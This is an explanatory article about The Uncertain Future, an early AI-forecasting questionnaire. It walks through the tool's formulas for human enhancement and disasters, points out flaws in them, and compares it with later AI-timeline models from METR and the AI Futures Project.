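Producing a new generation no longer requires waiting 16 to 18 years for a child to reach sexual maturity. Only the final embryos grow into children. The developers expected opposition from anyone who objects to discarding fertilised eggs, but thought parents would probably adopt the method in time, as they had other medical procedures.

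Four of the five sub-questions were about this technique. The developers chose it because it relies on existing technologies and well-understood biology, according to *Question 9*, the help page for the first sub-question. That sub-question was when sequencing a human genome would cost less than $1,000. The page's buttons give dates between 2010 and 2014. The earliest is for the geneticist George Church, who had promised in 2008 that the $1,000 genome would arrive the following year.

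The second sub-question asked when scientists could reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Its three buttons gave 2015, 2018 and 2020, and the 2018 setting came from the Hinxton Group, a panel of experts that expected success within 5 to 15 years of 2008. (Such cells are still not in clinical use, according to Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *In vitro gametogenesis*.)

For the third, visitors estimated how many average scientists one selected scientist could replace, fifty years after the $1,000 genome. The button for the writer Malcolm Gladwell, who argued that extra ability matters little above a certain level, gives about 1.3. A setting based on the heritability of IQ gives 2. The highest setting gives 100, with a range from about 3 to 3,000. It comes from a study by David Lubinski and colleagues of people who had scored in the top 0.01% on tests before age 13. By their mid-thirties,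 they had done about as well as students from leading American graduate programmes. Because the study compares two groups of high achievers, it provides little basis for saying that a member of either group could replace 100 average scientists.

The fourth asked how many children conceived each year with the selection technique would become researchers, both when the technique first became available and fifty years later. A setting for opponents of "designer babies" holds the number at ten a year. The other settings start at ten and rise to a middle value of about 160,000. Two of them use identical numbers, although one is described as slow adoption and the other as fast.

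As a guide, the developers told visitors that about 135 million children are born each year and that 5 in 1,000 become researchers. They gave the total as roughly 7 million, but those figures give about 675,000. Anyone who used the larger number to judge what counts as wide adoption could have entered ten times too many selected researchers.

The fifth sub-question covered every other kind of enhancement, including drugs, implants and brain-computer interfaces. Visitors entered a multiplier for the whole world's scientific progress in 2070. The multiplier starts at 1 in 2010 and grows by a constant percentage each year. The model again makes one random draw for the whole period.

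### Science years

A *science year* is the amount of research that an unenhanced world would do in one calendar year. According to *A9 Math*, the number of science years completed in a calendar year is

*S* = *M* × (100,000 + *E*) / 100,000,

where *M* is the multiplier from the fifth sub-question and 100,000 is the assumed number of ordinary researchers. *E* is the number of ordinary researchers that the selected scientists aged 20 or over could replace. The genetic knowledge available when a scientist was conceived fixes that person's effectiveness for life. Nobody contributes before the age of 20, and none of the selected scientists dies or retires before 2070.

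Suppose that from 2030 parents conceive 1,000 such children a year, each of whom will do the work of ten ordinary researchers, and that *M* stays at 1. Nothing changes until 2050, when the first group starts work. By 2060 all 11 groups conceived from 2030 to 2040 are working. Together they do the work of 110,000 ordinary researchers, so that year's output is (100,000 + 110,000) / 100,000, or 2.1 science years.

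The tool added up the science years and looked up the result on the A6 curve. In this example, the selected scientists contribute about 6.6 extra science years from 2050 to 2060, so an AI that would otherwise have arrived in about 2067 arrives in 2060. By 2070 they have contributed about 23 extra science years, so A9 for 2070 equals A6 for 2093. With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain and McCarthy's date for other AI, that raises the probability for 2070 from 60% to about 77%.

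The 20-year delay limits the effect. A child conceived after 2050 contributes nothing before the model ends, however gifted. Even very optimistic answers have little effect until late in the period. One such set of answers has a $1,000 genome in 2010, artificial sperm and eggs in 2018, the middle value of 100 from Lubinski's setting, and adoption that rises to 160,000 children a year. With these answers, the world completes barely more than one science year in 2050, about 1.4 in 2060 and roughly eight in 2070. With Gladwell's 1.3 in place of 100, the figure for 2070 is only about 1.3.

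The multiplier has no such delay, so a modest value for it can have more effect than the answers to the four questions on embryos. If *M* reaches 2 in 2070, it adds about 6 science years by 2040 and 27 by 2070, more than the 23 from the selected children in the example. Visitors interested in a speed-up before 2050 needed to think hardest about the fifth sub-question, which was the broadest.

The formula counts a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. That would be true only if researchers could divide up all the work and never had to wait for one result before starting on the next. The formula also uses a base of 100,000 researchers. With 675,000 future researchers born each year, the world would have far more scientists than that, so the base makes sense only for a narrower group, such as those whose work bears on AI. But the fourth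 sub-question counted selected children who entered any field of research, so adding all of them to this base overstates the speed-up.

Faster research also moves the whole A6 curve, including the parts that depend on cheaper chips and on the leading project's budget. It doesn't improve the enhancement methods themselves or bring disasters forward, so smarter biologists in the model don't make it easier to engineer a plague. The developers list both omissions in the FAQ as potential inaccuracies.

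### A10: AI or disaster

The last graph shows the chance that either kind of disruption has happened. The formula in *A10 Math* again assumes independence:

A10 = A8 + A9 − A8 × A9.

If the visitor expects no speed-up, A9 is the same as A6. With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, A6 for 2070 was 0.60, so A10 is 0.54 + 0.60 − 0.32, or about 0.81 using unrounded figures. With Bostrom's estimate, A6 was 0.41 and A10 is about 0.73. The gap between two visitors who use these estimates shrinks from 19 points in A6 to 9 in A10, because a disaster disrupts many of the runs in which they disagree.

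A10 doesn't show which event comes first. For the visitor with 0.81, following the two curves decade by decade gives a rough answer. AI arrives first in about 40% of runs, a disaster comes first in about 41%, and neither happens by 2070 in the remaining 19%. A visitor with much earlier AI dates and a lower risk of war could get the same 0.81 with AI first in nearly every case.

The same calculation shows why it matters whether A9 already accounts for disasters. If it doesn't, its 60% is the chance of AI by 2070 assuming no disasters, and the chance with disasters included is 40%.

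The site's explanations conflict on whether A9 includes disasters. The A9 version of *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* describes the graph as combining Q9 with the catastrophes in A8. *A9 Math* derives the whole graph without mentioning a disaster, and the short explanation of A10, which has the same title as the A9 version, describes A9 as AI with enhancement only. The formula for A10 fits this second account because it needs a probability of AI that disasters have not already reduced. The documentation therefore favours an A9 without disasters, but does not establish what the applet calculated. If the applet included disasters in A9 and then applied the published formula, it counted them twice. In the example, A9 would then be 0.40 and A10 would be about 0.72 instead of 0.81, understating the chance of a disruption.

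## Judging the answers, and what became of the tool

A graph's accuracy depended on the numbers the visitor entered. The developers' remedy for overconfidence was to widen the curves, which generally moves a probability towards 50% and so can make AI look either more or less likely. The Hawkins setting for Q6 has a middle year of 2050 and gives AI a 77% chance by 2070. If its uncertainty factor rises from 1.26 to 1.58, the chance falls to 52%. The same change to the Hofstadter setting, whose middle year is 2098, raises the chance from 18% to 30%.

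In The Uncertain Future's FAQ, the developers advise visitors not to shade their answers to be on the safe side, because caution should affect what people do rather than what they believe. Someone who thinks early AI would be especially dangerous should prepare harder for it, but should not call it more probable for that reason. Visitors who feared that others would exaggerate a figure could still enter an honest one and view the result in private.

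Anchoring is harder to avoid, since even a random number can pull a guess towards it. The developers told visitors to form their own estimates. They also suggested that visitors clear their minds and take the questionnaire again, because the average of guesses made at different times is often more accurate than a single guess. Averaging reduces errors that vary between sittings, but it does little about a default value that pulls both guesses in the same direction.

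One user who posted results online drew curves wide enough to cover nearly all the sample settings. From these, the tool calculated a 70% chance of a working brain copy by 2070, about 90% for AI of any kind and about 48% for a disaster. Drawing curves this way guards against overconfidence, but it makes the user's uncertainty depend on which experts the developers chose. The user did not "deeply endorse" the results, partly because some beliefs did not fit the questions. For example, the user suspected that designer babies might slow research, and that a small nuclear exchange might speed it up by justifying military spending.

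This kind of mismatch can also explain why the graph differs from a visitor's overall impression. Suppose the graph shows 60% and the visitor had directly guessed 30%. If the visitor guessed low because big software projects usually run late, they should probably keep some of that doubt, since none of the questions cover delays.

### Uncertainties that move together

The developers list the assumption of independence first among their simplifications, and it is probably the most serious. They give three reasons why errors might be correlated. The level of detail needed to copy a brain affects both hardware and neuroscience. More broadly, a visitor may be too optimistic about all technology, or society may have a general rate of progress that nobody knows.

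Suppose a visitor is sure that AI is possible but thinks a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast world, sufficient hardware and sufficient brain knowledge each have a 40% chance of existing by 2030, and non-neuromorphic AI has a 10% chance. By 2070, each of the three has a 90% chance. In the slow world, each has no chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2070. The tool doesn't let the visitor enter the two worlds separately, so they have to enter averages: 20% for hardware, 20% for brain knowledge and 5% for non-neuromorphic AI by 2030, and 50% for each by 2070.

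| Calculation | AI by 2030 | No AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages treated as independent, as in the tool | 8.8% | 37.5% |
| Each world calculated separately, then averaged | 12.2% | 45.5% |

The tool therefore understates the chances of both very early AI and long stagnation, as the developers acknowledged. The two errors have different causes. Copying a brain requires both hardware and knowledge, so this route is more likely to have succeeded by any given date if the two tend to arrive together. In the example, its chance of success by 2070 is 41%, where the tool would give 25%. Taken alone, the developers' example of the level of detail therefore only makes AI earlier. The extra chance of stagnation comes from the link between the two routes to AI. If they tend to fail in the same world, one is less likely to succeed when the other fails.

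The model already used a single random draw for "disaster-proneness", and the same technique could have helped. A similar draw for technological progress, shared by the questions on hardware, brain knowledge and other AI, would have made both extremes more likely. Visitors would have had to answer one more question, about how strongly their uncertainties were linked.

### The model the developers wanted

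Rayhawk and colleagues called the website "an early trial project" and hoped that historical data would constrain its successors. A commenter on David_Gerard's *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a July 2012 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, wrote that the software was "mostly supposed to be a conceptual demonstration" and that a better guide to forecasting would use past observations more directly.

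The commenter thought the most important addition would be *stochastic differential equations*, which describe a quantity that follows a trend but is also subject to random shocks. A forecaster could fit such an equation to the past price of computing. The forecast would then include uncertainty about both the true slope of the trend and future shocks. The program displayed past data beside Q2, but visitors set their curves by eye and could ignore the data.

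### What has happened since 2009

Some of the tool's errors came from its structure. Others came from its sample settings, and a visitor could have avoided those by entering other numbers.

Several of the settings now look wrong, including Markram's date for knowledge of the brain and all three dates for making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. In the model, even if iterated embryo selection became available in 2027, the first researchers born through it would not start work until 2047.

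Other predictions look better. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, judges in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg did well compared with their contemporaries, although Moravec's first date for human-level AI was 2010. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg had both predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s. The Uncertain Future included Kurzweil's date of 2029 only as a setting for knowledge of the brain, and Q6, on AI that does not copy the brain, had no button for him.

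AI progress has followed the route covered by Q6. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. They fit the developers' definition of non-neuromorphic AI because they do not copy the brain's architecture. However, the developers also described such AI as the work of programmers using a theory of intelligence, which does not fit these systems. Their makers can build them without understanding in detail how they work, as with a copied brain.

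The structural fault was that Q6 asked only for a single guess and had no budget, so the tool's treatment of hardware and money had no effect on the route that turned out to need large amounts of both. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the frontier AI companies at around $20 billion in 2025, growing about fourfold a year. These sums do not refute the $10 million setting for Q4, which was for brain simulation.

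Applying the hardware questions to both routes would not have been enough, because Q3 asked how much computing power it takes to *run* a brain. That suits a copied brain, which keeps what the original learned. A neural network must first be trained, which takes far more computation than a moment of use. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, one of the earlier models that the AI Futures Project discusses, estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain and gave a middle date of 2050.

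The tool also held the computing requirement constant. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that in January 2026 better software was making AI about five times more efficient each year, while computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. At the software rate alone, seven years of progress would close the 63,000-fold gap between the Kurzweil and Bostrom settings for Q3. Brain simulations might not improve that fast, but assuming no improvement makes AI look too distant.

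### AI that speeds up AI research

The Uncertain Future has no term for AI systems that help to build better ones. The model stops at human-level AI, so its developers could ignore what such an AI would do next, but weaker systems already help researchers. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated their coding speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in a survey about a model released in September 2025, and at 4 times in April 2026. The group suspects that these estimates are too high. METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

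A visitor could have tried to enter this effect in Q9, as a multiplier on the world's scientific progress. But the multiplier grew at a constant rate, so making research twice as fast by 2026 would have meant entering about 13 for 2070, which would also have made research in 2018 about 40% faster than normal. The multiplier could not depend on how good AI had become, so the model had no feedback.

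METR's simplified model shows how such a feedback works. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly, and people must do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*).

If AI does half the tasks, people can finish the other half in half the time, so research goes twice as fast. At 99% automation, it goes 100 times as fast. Faster research produces better AI, which raises *f*, the share of tasks automated, and speeds up research again. More computing power also raises *f*, while new improvements become harder to find. METR guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and from that starting point the model's middle date for 99% automation was in 2032.

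The AI Futures Project's interactive website contains a more detailed version of this process, in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the "Automated Coder", at which point a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.
2. AI takes over *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
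3. AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to a process that fizzles out until more computing power is available.

Visitors can change the parameters, as they could in The Uncertain Future. They can also choose how the model estimates the capability required for an Automated Coder, which The Uncertain Future did not allow. One method uses *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The others use AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. A visitor who chooses time horizon can also decide whether its growth accelerates.

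The speed-up method is the group's favourite, and a simple version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated that AI currently doubled the speed of coding, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months.

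If the current speed-up were only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take about 44 months. So even a large disagreement about the current speed-up changes the date by less than two years, if the doubling time is right.

The full model is more sensitive to some of its assumptions. METR counts 33 parameters in the original version, against 8 in its own, and found that changing one of the 33, which determines whether the growth in time horizon accelerates, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The extra detail gives users more to disagree about productively, but also more numbers they can only guess. The group itself says data support only some of the model's values.

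Members of the group also face the old question of whether to trust a model's separate estimates or their own overall impression. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the model's middle date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured an earlier date than the model's but mostly deferred to it. By the following spring, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

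In the mid-2026 update, all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged they might have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting the speed-up parameters.

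The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down, so they are closest to The Uncertain Future's "business as usual" graphs. The older tool also had questions about wars and restrictive governments, and it included these in the final result.

### Reception, code and browsers

The Uncertain Future attracted little public discussion. LessWrong's wiki entry on technological forecasting describes it as an attempt to avoid the danger of detailed stories by considering outcomes that could come about in several ways. The entry uses the institute's later name, MIRI, and still calls the tool a beta.

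The tool also came up in the 2012 discussion of Nick Szabo's essay, which argued that low probabilities for dramatic outcomes usually reflect poor evidence rather than known odds. One participant called The Uncertain Future the most reasonable public tool for drawing out a "coherent opinion" on human-level AI, and challenged a critic of the institute to work through it. Another, discussing the case for donating to the institute, objected to treating vague feelings as probabilities. The objection applies equally to the questionnaire, which can make such feelings consistent without making them better informed.

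One user complained that each number typed into a box reverted when the next box was selected, and that after about Q6 the program stopped explaining what the values meant. Another thought the institute had put a fair amount of work into the project but that people had largely forgotten it.

The developers planned to improve the tool, and the Singularity Institute's README links to a research grant proposal for that work. Salamon and others were also developing a separate model of AI risk in MATLAB, a programming environment for mathematics. The code for The Uncertain Future, which the institute had announced as open source in 2011, appeared in a public repository on 27 April 2012. Its licence, the AGPL, lets anyone modify the program but requires those who run a modified version as an online service to share their changes. According to a catalogue entry for the Singularity Institute's code,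 the repository was last updated on 29 April 2012 and had a single fork, or derived copy, by January 2025.

In 2013 a user pointed out that Java in the browser was "effectively dead" and asked for a version without applets. A later copy of The Uncertain Future's front page, which names MIRI as the developer, still lists Java 6 or later as a requirement and recommends Firefox, Opera or Safari. Current versions of those browsers do not run Java applets, so the questionnaire will not work in them.
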